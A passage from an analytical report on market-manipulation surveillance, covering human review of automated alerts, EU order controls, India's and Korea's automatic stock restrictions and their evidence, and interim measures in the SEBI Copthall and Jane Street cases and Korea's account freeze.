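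Recording both judgements also lets a firm measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a method from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which counts how often wrong advice from the machine overturns a correct judgement. A firm can do this only for cases where it knows the right answer.

A firm can test whether analysts correct the machine's mistakes by slipping past cases with known outcomes, or realistic invented ones, into the normal queue. Half of these seeded cases could be honest trading with a high score and a damning summary, to see whether analysts clear it anyway. There is little direct evidence that seeding improves alert review, but it measures something that no other record shows. A precise measurement takes many cases. If an analyst catches 16 of 20 seeded manipulators, her true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The seeded cases must also resemble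 real alerts, or analysts will learn to recognise them.

The best check on alerts that software closes automatically is a second review of a random sample. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a strict version for payment fraud, in which software may decide cases only in score ranges where recent random audits support it, and analysts decide the rest. The audits have to be large. If 300 randomly chosen closures contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, and in the invented market, software that closed every alert unread would have an error rate of 0.9%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, reviewers would need about 3,000 closures without a mistake.

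Random samples also help compare reviewers fairly. Alves and colleagues point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer* that a deferral system may give the best analyst the hardest cases, which makes her look worse than the others. They suggest sending every analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging performance on those.

Tracking how often reviewers overturn the system is the cheapest remedy, but its results are the easiest to misread. Suppose the software makes 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and two reviewers each overturn 20. The first overturns 18 wrong recommendations and two right ones, while the second overturns two wrong ones and 18 right ones. Both have an overturn rate of 10%, but only the first improves on the system's recommendations. A rate near zero needs a closer look because the system may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped reading. Seeded cases make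 the overturn rate informative because they let the firm calculate it separately for right and wrong recommendations.

In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a technology executive cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's customer-service agent. He concludes that banks should use human judgement where it changes the outcome. He works for a software vendor, but the advice suits alert review. A firm could let software close exact duplicates, subject to audit, and require anyone about to escalate a case or block an account to record their judgement first.

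## Which trading restrictions are already automatic?

Software already blocks individual orders and shuts down trading algorithms without waiting for a person to decide. In India and South Korea, stock exchanges also restrict trading in whole stocks when prices cross set thresholds. Staff announce these restrictions, but nobody has to find manipulation first. A blocked order usually does little harm, because the trader can correct and resend it, but a restriction on a stock can last for months, and most of the people it affects are innocent.

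### Orders and algorithms

The main EU rules for firms that trade by algorithm are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). Before an order leaves the firm, software must check it against several limits. A price collar blocks or cancels an order whose price is outside a set range. Other limits stop orders of unusual size or value, and a message limit prevents the firm from sending too many orders, changes and cancellations.

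Suppose a trader wants to sell 500 shares in the small order book from the first section, but types 50,000 and a price of $9.00. The order would fill all the buy orders, which total 1,200 shares, and leave the other 48,800 shares on offer a dollar below the previous price. Either a 10,000-share size limit or a 5% price collar would block it.

Firms also need a throttle that counts how often an algorithm has repeated its strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the trading system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

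The kill switch is more drastic. The European Commission requires every such firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue it is connected to, as an emergency measure. A person can trigger the cancellation, so it need not be automatic.

People also take over after a real-time alert. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk team that doesn't report to that trader must both monitor it while it is trading. Article 16 of the European Commission's regulation requires alerts within five seconds of the event. The firm must then act as soon as possible, which may mean withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. An algorithm that sends 200 orders a second could send 1,000 before the alert appears, so the limits on outgoing orders have to prevent the worst damage.

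Trading venues have similar controls as a second line of defence. A companion regulation, reproduced by the legal publisher Better Regulation, requires them to limit how many orders each member sends per second. They must also be able to suspend a member's access and, in some circumstances, cancel its orders.

These controls are mainly meant to prevent disorderly trading, and they are poor at stopping manipulation. The spoofer in the first section posted orders for 2,000 shares at prices close to the market, which most size limits and price collars would allow. A strict message limit might slow her down, but it would also slow honest market makers.

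Blocking an order does not imply wrongdoing, because the software checks only the order's price, its size or the number of messages. It treats a typing error the same way as an attempted manipulation. The trader can fix a mistake in seconds. If the order was intentional, the firm can release it in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has checked it and a designated person has approved it.

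Blocking an urgent order can still do harm. Suppose a market maker has sold options and must buy 100,000 shares to hedge them, but its size limit is 50,000. If approval takes ten minutes and the share price rises by ten cents, the delay costs the firm $10,000. Price collars are also most likely to block honest orders on volatile days, when hedging matters most. A kill switch cancels orders but leaves the firm's holdings in place, so it can cancel orders that would have reduced a dangerous position. And if several market makers withdraw at once, everyone else has fewer orders to trade against.

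### India's surveillance measures

India's Additional Surveillance Measure (ASM) restricts trading in stocks with sharp price moves, often where a few customers do much of the trading. The current rules are in NSE's *FAQ on Additional Surveillance Measure (ASM)* (2026), published by the National Stock Exchange. Several of the tests have the form

required price move = 25% + beta × rise in the market index.

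Beta measures how strongly the stock usually moves with the index. If beta is 1.5 and the index has risen 4%, the stock must have moved at least 31% to be restricted. This keeps a general market rise from triggering restrictions on every stock that rises with it.

The short-term programme has two stages and the long-term one has four. The table follows an invented stock in a company worth more than ₹5 billion while the index stays flat. The stock's 25 largest customers account for 35% of the trading throughout, above the 30% that most of these stages require.

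| Price move | Stage | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| ₹100 to ₹130 in five trading days | Short-term I | Traders must deposit at least 50% of a trade's value as margin |
| ₹130 to ₹169 in another five | Short-term II | Margin rises to 100% |
| Reaches ₹205, more than double its price 60 trading days earlier | Long-term I | Margin stays at 100% |
| ₹205 to ₹267 in five | Long-term II | The daily price limit falls from 20% to 10% |
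| ₹267 to ₹347 in five | Long-term III | The daily price limit falls to 5% |
| ₹347 to ₹437 in five | Long-term IV | Traders can no longer offset purchases against sales when they settle |

The last stage is hard to reach. With a 5% daily limit, a stock can rise by at most 27.6% in five days, so it has to rise by nearly the maximum every day. If the index gained 2% and the stock's beta was 1.5, the threshold would be 28%, which the stock could not reach. But a stock can also go straight to the last stage under other tests, including one for stocks that have at least tripled in a year and already have a tight daily limit.

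The exchange reviews a stock in the short-term programme from the sixth or sixteenth trading day, depending on which test it met, and removes it if it no longer qualifies. A stock in the long-term programme must stay for at least 90 calendar days and then leaves one stage at a time, with weekly reviews. Some tests also cover the past year, so a stock whose price more than tripled in a single month could continue to qualify for most of the following year, even if the price had long since settled, provided that a few customers still dominated the trading.

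A second programme, the Graded Surveillance Measure (GSM), started in 2017 and selects companies whose share prices look too high for their finances. Aggarwal, Bhatia and Zaveri describe its original form in *Rules vs. discretion in market surveillance*. A company could be included if it had little net worth and few fixed assets, and either made a loss or had a price-to-earnings ratio more than twice the market's. At the first stage, traders only saw a warning on their screens. At the higher stages, people could trade the stock only once a week or once a month, and buyers had to deposit up to twice the value of the trade. According to the broker Geojit's *What is Graded Surveillance Measure (GSM)?*, the programme now has four stages, and even the first imposes a 100% margin and a daily price limit of 5% or less.

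### South Korea's market alerts

The Korea Exchange labels fast-rising stocks in three steps: investment caution, investment warning and investment risk. A caution is mainly a signal to investors. Under a warning, buyers must pay the full price in cash and can't borrow to buy the stock, and holders can't use it as collateral, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Market Alert System with Three Stages*.

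A price rise of 60% in five days or 100% in fifteen can trigger a warning. A rise of 45% in five days is enough if the trading also looks unhealthy, for example if a few accounts do much of the buying. Asia Business Daily's *[News Terms] Can Stock Manipulation Be Prevented?* explains that the exchange first publishes a notice, then issues the warning if the stock meets the conditions again within ten days. If the price continues to soar, the exchange can halt trading for a day. Trading halts for another day if the stock is then designated a risk stock.

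Genematrix, a small listed company, went from a notice to a trading halt in 12 days, according to a Korea Exchange release. It received the notice on 9 August 2024 and a warning on 12 August. On 20 August the exchange announced that it might become a risk stock. The next day it became one, and trading was halted. By then the price had risen 149% since the end of July.

The Korea Exchange also has a measure for temporary overheating, based on price, turnover and volatility. It replaces continuous trading with periodic auctions, in which the exchange collects orders and matches them together at intervals. According to the exchange, the measure lasts three business days.

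In December 2025 the Korean system flagged the chipmaker SK Hynix, one of the country's largest companies. The stock met all three conditions: its price had more than tripled in a year, it had just reached its highest close in 15 trading days, and on at least four of those days ten accounts had done an unusually large share of the buying. But the obvious explanation was a boom in semiconductor shares. Warnings under the one-year test rose by 286% in 2025, to 105 of the year's 395, according to the Asia Business Daily's *3,026 'Market Alerts' Issued Last Year Amid Stock Market Overheating*. The Korean test at the time counted the whole rise in a share's price, including any part due to the market, whereas the Indian formula allows for market movements.

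In response, the exchange exempted the 100 largest companies from the one-year test, starting on 29 December, which took SK Hynix off the list (Asia Business Daily, *Korea Exchange to Exclude Top 100 Large-Cap Stocks from Investment Warning Designation*). On 26 May 2026 it exempted those companies from all investment warnings, reasoning that unfair trading is unlikely in such large stocks. That is plausible, since moving their prices takes a great deal of money. But Financial News' *No investment warning despite sharp gains in Samsung Electronics and SK hynix* (2026) quotes people in the industry who say that investors also treat the label as a sign of overheating. By 8 June, when the main Korean index fell 8.3% in a day, SK Hynix's share price had almost tripled again without a warning.

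### Do these restrictions calm prices?

Trading restrictions can appear to calm the market even when they don't, because exchanges apply them to stocks that have just moved sharply. Suppose prices move at random and an exchange flags every stock that rose at least 25% in five days. The flagged stocks might have risen by 30% on average. Over the next five days, their average change would be about zero, because random moves don't predict later ones. The average change would fall this much even if the exchange had imposed no restrictions.

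Chari and Inamdar, in *Effectiveness of Additional Surveillance Measures*, studied 218 cases of stocks entering the short-term ASM between November 2018 and February 2019. They estimated each stock's normal return from its earlier relationship with the market index and measured how far the actual return differed from it.

| | Number | Abnormal return, five days before entry | Abnormal return, five days after |
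|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks that had risen | 151 | +23.0% | −0.02% |
| Stocks that had fallen | 67 | −18.0% | +1.8% |
| All | 218 | +10.5% | −0.9% |

The study concludes that the measure helped curb abnormal price movements. But its figures are almost exactly what random prices would produce without any restriction. It had no comparison group, so it can't separate the two explanations. The average number of shares traded also fell by 44%, but it is unclear how much of this the measure caused, since trading often surges during a sharp price move and fades afterwards. Margin rules were also different at the time, with an extra charge aimed at the ten biggest customers.

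Aggarwal and colleagues used a stronger design. They collected data on 111 stocks that entered the GSM between March 2017 and March 2019, matched as many as they could with similar stocks outside it, and compared how the two groups changed. Stocks that received only the screen warning did about as well as their matches. Those that went straight to the next stage, with a daily price limit of 5% or less, fell further and further behind their matches over the first ten days.

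The restricted stocks also became harder to trade. Their prices moved more for each rupee traded, relative to the matched stocks. In the first three days, the median restricted stock's daily volume fell by about 4,800 shares more than its match's. Over ten days the gap was only about 1,600 shares, and the matched stocks lost more volume on average. The effect on volume is therefore less certain than the effect on price.

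Matching doesn't fully solve the selection problem, because the researchers matched companies on size, finances, share price and trading activity but not on recent price rises. If the restricted stocks had risen more beforehand, part of their later fall could have happened without the restrictions. Prices also rose relative to the matches when stocks left the programme, which supports the view that the restrictions lowered prices. But that comparison covered at most 31 stocks, and good news about a company could have caused both its exit and its price rise.

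Neither study measured the gap between buying and selling prices or tested volatility directly. A better test would compare stocks that barely crossed a threshold with stocks that barely missed it, such as those that rose 26% and 24% in five days. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the restriction. But traders who know the threshold might keep a price just below it, so a researcher would first have to check for an unusual number of stocks at 24%.

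The Korean evidence is weaker. The exchange reports that price rises slowed or slightly reversed after its alerts, based on the same before-and-after comparison. Of 105 companies that received a caution between 3 and 11 December 2025, 60 saw their share price fall the next day. If each had an even chance of falling, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six. Seven of the others rose 30% to 51% that day.

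Some traders seem to treat the label as a reason to buy. In May 2021, Samsung SPAC No. 4, a shell company set up to merge with a private business, rose by 380% in the six trading days after it received a caution. Users of online forums called such labels a badge of honour. A warning doesn't always stop a rise. Song reports in *Trading Halted Today for Designated High-Risk Stocks* that shares in the Korean company Semisysco gained more than 40% in the two days after their warning. The exchange halted trading and had to do so again three days later.

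### What shareholders lose

When an exchange wrongly restricts trading in a stock, it harms every holder. Suppose a retired teacher owns 1,000 shares worth ₹100 each. If buyers must now pay in full in advance, some of them will drop out, and she may get only ₹90 a share, a loss of ₹10,000. She may not be able to wait for the restriction to end. An investor who has borrowed against Korean shares may have to find other collateral at short notice. If the stock falls to its daily limit and no buyers remain at that price, holders can't sell until the next day.

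The original GSM was harsh on buyers. Someone who bought ₹100,000 of shares at the third of its seven stages had to deposit another ₹100,000 with the exchange. The exchange held the deposit until its next quarterly review, even if the buyer sold the shares the next morning. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a three-month wait would cost the buyer ₹2,500, or 2.5% of the purchase. This also hurt existing shareholders, because buyers facing that cost would offer less for the stock.

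These losses can occur even when the exchange is right about the manipulation. If five of a stock's 5,000 shareholders have manipulated it, a restriction on the stock also affects the 4,995 who did nothing wrong. This report counts each of those cases as a wrongful restriction. Some of these shareholders may benefit if the restriction ends a pump-and-dump before they buy more, but those who bought near the top still hold the shares and may find them harder to sell.

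### For and against automatic rules

Speed is the best argument for automatic restrictions. An order block works before any trade takes place, and India's long-term restrictions take effect on the third trading day after a stock qualifies. A court case can take years, as DRW's did. Formulas also treat stocks with the same figures alike, whoever owns them. An investor who knows the thresholds can work out how close a stock is to a restriction.

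The main argument against automatic restrictions is that formulas ignore context. The Korean test could not distinguish a chip boom from a price-rigging ring. Companies in the GSM didn't get a hearing, although Aggarwal and colleagues regard the restriction as a sanction in practice. A public formula also helps manipulators, not only investors. A gang could raise a price by 24% in five days and then sell, staying just below the Indian five-day threshold. It could also spread its trading over 200 accounts, so that the 25 largest customers do too little of the trading to meet most of the tests.

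Exchanges often respond to bad results by adding exceptions, which weakens the claim of equal treatment. Korea's top-100 exemption is at least a clear rule, but the draft also let the chair of the exchange's surveillance committee exempt any other stock if a warning would be clearly inappropriate, according to the Korea Economic Daily's *Korea Exchange to Exempt Top 100 Stocks by Market Cap*. An exchange official called this a safeguard for highly unusual situations. The clause is sensible, but a small company with no influence may find it harder to benefit.

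An exchange may not follow its own published rule. Aggarwal and colleagues checked the GSM criteria against company accounts and found that 34 of the 111 stocks had not met them. More than half of the companies that left GSM still had several of the weaknesses that had qualified them for it. The researchers suspect that the exchanges used their discretion. Differences between the researchers' database and the exchange's records could explain some of the cases, but a shareholder would have had the same trouble checking.

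### What makes automation acceptable?

Exchanges should at least publish their criteria for restricting a stock, because nobody can find mistakes without them. The GSM began in February 2017, but the exchange didn't publish its selection criteria until July 2018, and the study found no published rules for moving between the higher stages. The current ASM rules are far better in this respect. Investors can check the price tests from public data, but they can't check the share of trading by the 25 largest customers, so the exchange should publish that figure whenever it restricts a stock.

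An automatic restriction also shouldn't imply guilt. NSE states that inclusion in the ASM is not an adverse action against the company, and it does not name any trader. The disclaimer helps, but it can't prevent losses, because buyers respond to the higher margin and the warning on their screens. Automatic measures against a named trader, covered in the next section, are much harder to separate from an accusation.

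Short duration probably matters most. Under the action rule described earlier, weaker evidence can justify a brief restriction because it does little harm to innocent people. A blocked order, a one-day halt or three days of auctions is easily short enough. A 90-day minimum is hard to defend for a stock that met the test because of a takeover rumour which the company denied a day later.

An automatic exit test protects people from restrictions that everyone has forgotten to lift. It works only if its result can change quickly, which isn't possible when the test is based on the past year's prices. If a restriction lasts more than a few days, the exchange should also let the company or its shareholders point out an error, and someone with the power to lift the restriction should answer them within a week. Trading firms already have a similar arrangement for single blocked orders, where much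 less is at stake.

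## When may a trader be restricted before a case is proved?

India's regulator can ban a suspected manipulator from trading before the case is proved and before the suspect has had a chance to respond. South Korea's can freeze a suspect's accounts. The best reason for such powers is that money can disappear within days. This supports holding the disputed profits, and sometimes a narrow ban on the kind of trading under suspicion, but seldom shutting a firm out of the whole market, which can cost an innocent firm far more than the alleged manipulation earned.

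### Why act early, and why wait?

Proving a case takes years, but money can leave an account in minutes. That is why the US authorities in the pump-and-dump described earlier seized the proceeds before they indicted anyone. Manipulation can also continue while a case is unresolved. A spoofer who makes $5,000 a day will make about $1.25 million in a year of trading.

However, an interim restriction harms the trader from its first day, and the official who imposes it has heard only from the regulator's own staff. If the CFTC had been able to bar DRW from trading when it sued in 2013, the firm might have spent five years out of the market because of a theory the judge later rejected, and winning in court would not have restored the lost time.

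A regulator has to decide whether to restrict the trader, and whether to do so ex parte, meaning without hearing the trader first. The earlier action rule (act when the probability of guilt exceeds C / (B + C)) can help with both decisions. But for the decision to skip the hearing, the benefit B should include only what would be lost by waiting for it.

Suppose a hearing would take ten days to arrange, and a suspect has $1 million in an account. If he is guilty, there is a 30% chance that he will move the money once he hears of the case, so freezing it now is worth $300,000. If he is innocent, ten days without the money cost him $20,000. The rule then favours an immediate freeze if the probability of guilt is above about 6%, although a minimum standard of proof should also apply. If he could not move the money within ten days, an immediate freeze would have no benefit, so no amount of suspicion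 would justify skipping the hearing.

### SEBI and Copthall

On 3 August 2026 the Indian regulator, SEBI, introduced a closing auction for shares that have derivatives. Ordinary trading stops at 3:15 pm. From 3:20 traders enter orders at prices within 3% of a reference price, and the exchange publishes an indicative price, which can jump with every large order. The auction closes at a random moment between 3:28 and 3:30. The exchange then finds the single price for each share at which the most shares can change hands.

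On 13 August the auction also set the payout on that week's options on the Sensex, an index of 30 large companies. A call option pays the amount by which the index ends above a set level, and a put pays the amount by which it ends below. Copthall Mauritius Investment, a unit of JPMorgan, had bought calls and sold puts in equal numbers. Together these positions gained ₹123,400 for every point the index rose.

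SEBI's order, which accompanies the Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI Ex-Parte Interim Order in the matter of manipulative trades during CAS* (2026), reconstructs the auction second by second. At 3:20:42 Copthall entered orders worth ₹666 million to buy all 30 stocks at about 3% above their reference prices. The indicative index rose 362 points within two seconds. Copthall entered another ₹1.27 billion of buy orders from 3:24:08 and ₹981 million at 3:26:14, and cancelled the last batch seven seconds later. It made 86.6% of the auction's purchases by value. The index closed at 78,080, about 250 points above its level at 3:15.

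A Mumbai broker, Mansi Share and Stock Broking, pushed the index down instead, trading with its own money. It owned puts, which gain value when the index falls. From 3:21 it entered large sell orders in eight of the companies, most of them well below the reference price, and sold its puts while these orders held the index down. It then cancelled all of those orders, which covered 1.265 million shares, within four seconds, and the indicative index jumped 233 points. SEBI found no sign that the two firms were working together.

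Kamlesh Chandra Varshney, a full-time member of SEBI's board, signed the order on 19 August, six days after the trades. An AI-generated alert was reportedly one of the factors behind the case, but the order doesn't mention AI. It relies on logs of orders and trades and on the two firms' option positions. This is the right basis, because the evidence would be equally strong if a clerk had noticed the jump on a screen.

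The order impounded ₹29,616,000 (about $311,000) from Copthall and ₹7,164,773 from Mansi. It also barred both firms from the securities markets and, separately, from the closing auction. Press figures differ from those in the order. For example, Business Today's *CAS case* reports a penalty of ₹37 million on each firm, but that is roughly the total for both, and under the order, the money is held during an investigation, not as a penalty.

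Varshney gave two reasons for not waiting. Both firms already held options expiring on 20 August, the day after the order, so they could have repeated the conduct almost at once. He also wanted to keep the alleged gains within SEBI's reach. The first is a good reason for the auction ban. The second is weaker in Copthall's case, because the firm bought ₹11.9 billion more in Indian shares than it sold on the day of the auction alone, and was unlikely to disappear over ₹30 million.

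Under the order, the wider market ban would end as soon as the firms deposited the money. ZeroLive's *SEBI lifts ban on JPMorgan unit Copthall, Mansi over index manipulation charge*, which repeats a report by the news site Moneycontrol, dates the deposits to 20 August. Business Standard's *India lifts ban on JPMorgan Chase & Co unit* reported on 9 September that SEBI had lifted the ban, so the firms may have been out of the market for as little as a day or as long as three weeks. The auction ban remained in force, and SEBI was still investigating. It planned to hear each firm before issuing a further order.

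### What a hearing might have added

SEBI argued that Copthall had no economic reason to bid 3% above the reference price. That would be persuasive in ordinary trading, but in an auction everyone pays the same final price, so a high limit mainly ensures that the order trades. A buyer who just needed to own the shares by the close might bid the same way.

Copthall may have been such a buyer. Its options gave it roughly the same exposure as owning ₹9.6 billion of shares in the index, and they expired at the close. An investor who wanted to keep that exposure would have to replace the options with shares. Copthall's net purchases that day were of a similar size, although the order doesn't show how many of them were in index companies. Business Today, citing Bloomberg, reports that the unit also channels the investments of JPMorgan's clients into India, so some of the trades may have been made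 on a client's instructions.

This explanation does not account for several facts. Copthall had built about two-thirds of its option position that day. It made only ₹1.9 billion of its purchases in the auction that set the Sensex. SEBI estimates that it overpaid for those shares by ₹5.7 million, while the higher close improved its options result by five times as much. It is also hard to see why a buyer who needed the shares would withdraw ₹981 million of orders after seven seconds. A client's instruction or a trader's message might show whether the explanation is true, but the firm had no opportunity to produce one before the ban.

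A hearing could also have tested the sums. To calculate Copthall's gain, SEBI assumed that the Sensex would otherwise have closed at 77,840, because a similar index, the Nifty, had fallen 0.16% since the previous day. The difference from the actual close is 240 points, and

240 points × ₹123,400 per point = ₹29,616,000.

The assumption is reasonable, since the Sensex stood at 77,830 just before the auction. But SEBI didn't apply it to Mansi. It counted everything Mansi received for its original puts as a wrongful gain, reasoning that they would have expired worthless, as they did at 78,080. At 77,840, the puts would have paid about ₹9.6 million, more than the ₹7.2 million Mansi got by selling them.

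SEBI could defend the two methods by saying that each calculation removes one firm's orders and leaves the other's in place. Even then, a put sold at 3:22 would have had some value without Mansi's orders, because nobody yet knew where the index would close. This shows how uncertain the amount of an alleged gain can be after six days' work. It does not clear Mansi, whose cancelled orders look much like the spoofing described at the start of this report, and a trader can manipulate a market without making a profit.

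### SEBI and Jane Street

The case against Jane Street, an American trading firm, is about 1,600 times larger. SEBI's ex parte order of 3 July 2025, which lists the 18 days of Bank Nifty trading discussed earlier, named four of the firm's entities, according to Kansal (2025). It barred them from the market and impounded ₹48.4357 billion. Jane Street denies manipulation. SEBI lifted the ban after the firm paid the money into an escrow account, where neither side can spend it, and the National Stock Exchange of India informed brokers on 21 July (*SEBI directions in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street*, 2025).

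SEBI had not yet formally charged the firm. SEBI sources said in Lokmat Times' *Interim order against Jane Street not show cause notice, investigations to continue* (2025) that the order was not a show-cause notice, the document that sets out formal allegations for the accused to answer.

Urgency is harder to argue in Jane Street's case than in Copthall's. In December 2024 SEBI set up a team to examine the trades, and in February 2025 the National Stock Exchange sent Jane Street a caution, so the firm had known for months that its trading was under scrutiny. An official who had waited that long could probably have allowed two weeks for a hearing, at least on the ban.

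SEBI's best answer is that the caution had not worked. According to Tiwari, in *Jane Street to SAT*, Jane Street's lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that the firm stopped trading for a few weeks after the caution and then resumed. If SEBI is right about the trading, other investors lost money each further day it continued. But the lawyer also said that nobody had told the firm what counted as a "large" position. If that is true, SEBI banned the firm for exceeding a limit that had not been defined.

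#### The earlier reviews

Jane Street says that the National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and SEBI's own surveillance department in December 2024 found no evidence that its trades had moved index prices to benefit its options, and that both advised against going further. The firm says that their reviews covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months in SEBI's later order, as Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case* reports. It also says that SEBI opened the new inquiry after a complaint from a hedge fund based in the United Arab Emirates.

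The two clean reviews should count in the firm's favour, but they could not decide the case, especially since each left out ten months or more. For example, a review might clear 95% of innocent firms but also 50% of guilty ones, because the alleged strategy is new and spread over several markets. If the other evidence made guilt and innocence equally likely, one clean review would lower the probability of guilt from 50% to about 34%, and two independent ones would lower it to about 22%. The second review would add little if it mostly relied on the first.

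#### The dispute over documents

Jane Street has asked for these reviews, SEBI's correspondence with the exchange, the hedge fund's complaint, and detailed order and trade logs. SEBI replies that, at this stage, it has to share only the material it relied on. It calls the request a fishing expedition. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI also accuses the firm of stalling.

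The two sides disagree about what SEBI has handed over. *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that, according to SEBI's lawyer, the firm had received the trading data with only the counterparties' names removed. SEBI argued that these names were irrelevant because it had not accused the firm of colluding with anyone. That is a fair point about names, since the firm could show who moved first from times, prices and quantities alone. But in the Copthall order, SEBI promised to give both firms the names of other traders that it had left out of the published version.

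The earlier reviews, by contrast, are a small number of documents that bear directly on whether SEBI had good grounds for its order. If disclosure is limited to what the regulator relied on, it will leave out the evidence the regulator set aside, which is the same selection problem as in the Mizuho case.

Jane Street's lawyer also said that a computer file shows SEBI officials wrote part of an internal report on "extended marking the close" on 23 July 2025, twenty days after the order. SEBI uses the term for manipulation of the closing price over a longer period than the last few minutes. But he acknowledged that the order itself refers to the concept, so the file's date can't show that officials invented it afterwards.

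In September 2025, the tribunal told SEBI to explain why it couldn't share more documents with Jane Street, and to pause its own hearings with the firm in the meantime (Asianet Newsable, *Jane Street Vs SEBI*). After more hearings a year later, the tribunal reserved its order on 21 October 2026 (Tiwari, 2026, *Jane Street appeal*). It doesn't appear to have ruled by early December, and its ruling will concern only the documents.

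More than fifteen months after the ban, nobody has decided whether Jane Street manipulated the index. Part of the delay comes from the firm's appeal, though a firm can hardly answer a 105-page order without arguing about the evidence. Meanwhile, SEBI holds the money in an escrow account. If Jane Street could earn five percentage points a year more than the account pays, the wait had cost the firm about ₹3 billion by the October hearing.

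### South Korea's account freeze

South Korea gave its regulator a narrower power in April 2025, described in the Financial Services Commission's *New Sanctions Mechanisms on Unfair Trading and Illegal Short Sale Activities* (2025). The commission can require a bank or broker to stop payments from an account it suspects was used for manipulation or other unfair trading. The freeze can cover all or part of the account and last up to six months, and the commission can renew it once for another six. The bank or broker must notify the account holder after imposing the freeze or risk a fine of up to 18 million won.

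The holder has 60 days from learning of the freeze to apply for its release. The commission must answer within 30 days, or within 60 if it extends the deadline. It can lift the freeze if the authorities officially recognise that the holder was not involved, if an investigating authority withdraws its request, or if a court has already seized the assets. The last ground suggests that the freeze is meant to hold the assets until a court can order their seizure.

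These deadlines are better than none, but an innocent shopkeeper who applied on the first day could still wait two months for an answer, with rent and wages to pay. It would help if the commission froze only an amount equal to the suspected profit, which the rules allow but don't require.

The law treats trading bans separately. The commission can exclude people from the market for up to five years, depending on how serious the violation was, but the announcement describes this as a measure against those who have broken the rules. A suspect can therefore lose access to their money before a finding, but a formal trading ban has to wait for one. SEBI, by contrast, banned both Copthall and Jane Street first and let them back in when they paid.

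The Securities and Futures Commission, a body within the Financial Services Commission, first used the freeze on 23 September 2025. The suspects included former private-equity executives and wealthy owners of hospitals and private academies. The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Response Team Uncovers 100 Billion Won Large-Scale Stock Manipulation* reports that the group had spread its trades over dozens of accounts, made 23 billion won and still held shares worth about 100 billion won. Investigators searched the suspects' premises on the morning of the freeze, according to the newspaper's *Speed Has Been Proven, Now Consistency Must Follow*.

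Timing the freeze to coincide with the search made sense, because suspects learn from a search that they are under investigation and then have a reason to move their money. Digital Today reports that the Financial Services Commission later said the two measures had stopped the group as it was extending the scheme from the textile company DI Dongil to a second share. That is plausible, but the search and the freeze happened together, so the effect of the freeze alone can't be determined. The case was also strong from the start, since there was enough evidence for searches and the authorities were likely to choose the first target of a new power carefully.

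In July 2025 the authorities promised to freeze accounts quickly when they "highly suspected" illegal profits (Financial Services Commission, *Authorities Lay Out Plans to Stamp Out Unfair Trading Activities*, 2025). This standard is stricter than plain suspicion, but it is a policy statement with no defined threshold, and weaker cases will test how it is applied.

Korean officials have also considered adding a similar freeze to a planned law on digital assets (김, 2026). The case for acting quickly is even stronger for crypto, because a suspect can move tokens from an exchange to a private wallet within minutes, and no Korean bank or broker can freeze them there. But if the authorities froze every account that the grouping software described earlier links to a suspect, some strangers could lose access to their money because their accounts resemble the suspect's.

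### Why holding the money usually does less harm

Suppose a trading firm makes $100,000 a day in honest profit and is accused of making $1 million by manipulating closing prices. All the numbers in the table are invented. They are based on a 30% chance that a guilty firm would hide the money unless stopped, and $500,000 of further harm over the next 20 trading days if a guilty firm carries on.

| Measure | Harm if innocent | Benefit if guilty | Act when probability of guilt exceeds |
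|---|---|---|---|
| Hold $1 million for a year | $50,000 | $300,000 | 14% |
| Ban from the closing auction for 20 trading days | $100,000 | $500,000 | 17% |
| Ban from the whole market for 20 trading days | $2,000,000 | $500,000 | 80% |

In this example, the auction ban prevents as much manipulation as the full ban, because all the suspected conduct takes place in the auction, but it does a twentieth of the harm to an innocent firm. That advantage would shrink if the firm could easily manipulate prices at other times of day. A regulator shouldn't act at a probability of 14% just because the figures in the table would justify it, for the reasons given earlier for a minimum probability. But the gap between the measures would remain even if the numbers changed considerably.

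Holding money is also more private. A regulator has to tell every broker about a market ban so that they can enforce it, but it needs to tell only the bank to hold a sum of money. The Indian exchanges' circulars about the ban named the firms. SEBI published both orders, so its suspects didn't benefit from this privacy, but a hold on money could have been kept private. In September 2025, two months after SEBI lifted the ban, Jane Street was still staying out of the Indian market and cited the damage to its reputation.

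For a private trader, however, a freeze can do more harm than a trading ban. If the disputed $1 million is his life savings, he may lose his house after a year without access to it, while a 20-day ban would be a nuisance. The harm also depends on the amount frozen. SEBI would have done far more harm if it had impounded all of the ₹432.89 billion that it says Jane Street made from index options. It impounded only about a ninth, because it counted only the gains that it attributed to manipulation.

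### What a payment proves

A firm that pays a deposit to end a ban has not admitted anything. In the example above, a full ban costs the firm $100,000 a day, while leaving $1 million on deposit costs it about $137 a day, so any firm would pay at once, whether innocent or guilty. The payment therefore has a likelihood ratio of about one and should not change an observer's opinion of the firm.

The end of the ban didn't show that Copthall was innocent either. SEBI's order lifted the market ban automatically once the money arrived, without any official having to reconsider the evidence. The full ban therefore worked mainly as pressure to pay. If SEBI had thought Copthall too dangerous to trade at all, a deposit of $311,000 from a unit of JPMorgan would not have made it safe. The auction ban, which the payment didn't lift, is the part of the order that guards against a repeat.

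Tying the ban to a payment is also unfair to suspects with less money. Two traders could face identical evidence, and the one who could raise the deposit would be back in the market the next day, while the other would stay out until SEBI or the tribunal decided otherwise. Under a better order, the second trader would deposit what they can afford and face only the trading limits that the evidence supports.

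A regulator can suspend a ban even after a finding if the traders pay what it ordered. According to a circular from the Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India (2026), SEBI agreed in August 2026 to pause a one-year ban on a broker, Madhav Stock Vision, and two individuals once they had deposited the whole penalty and the disputed profits. They had appealed to the tribunal, and paying did not prevent them from pursuing the appeal.

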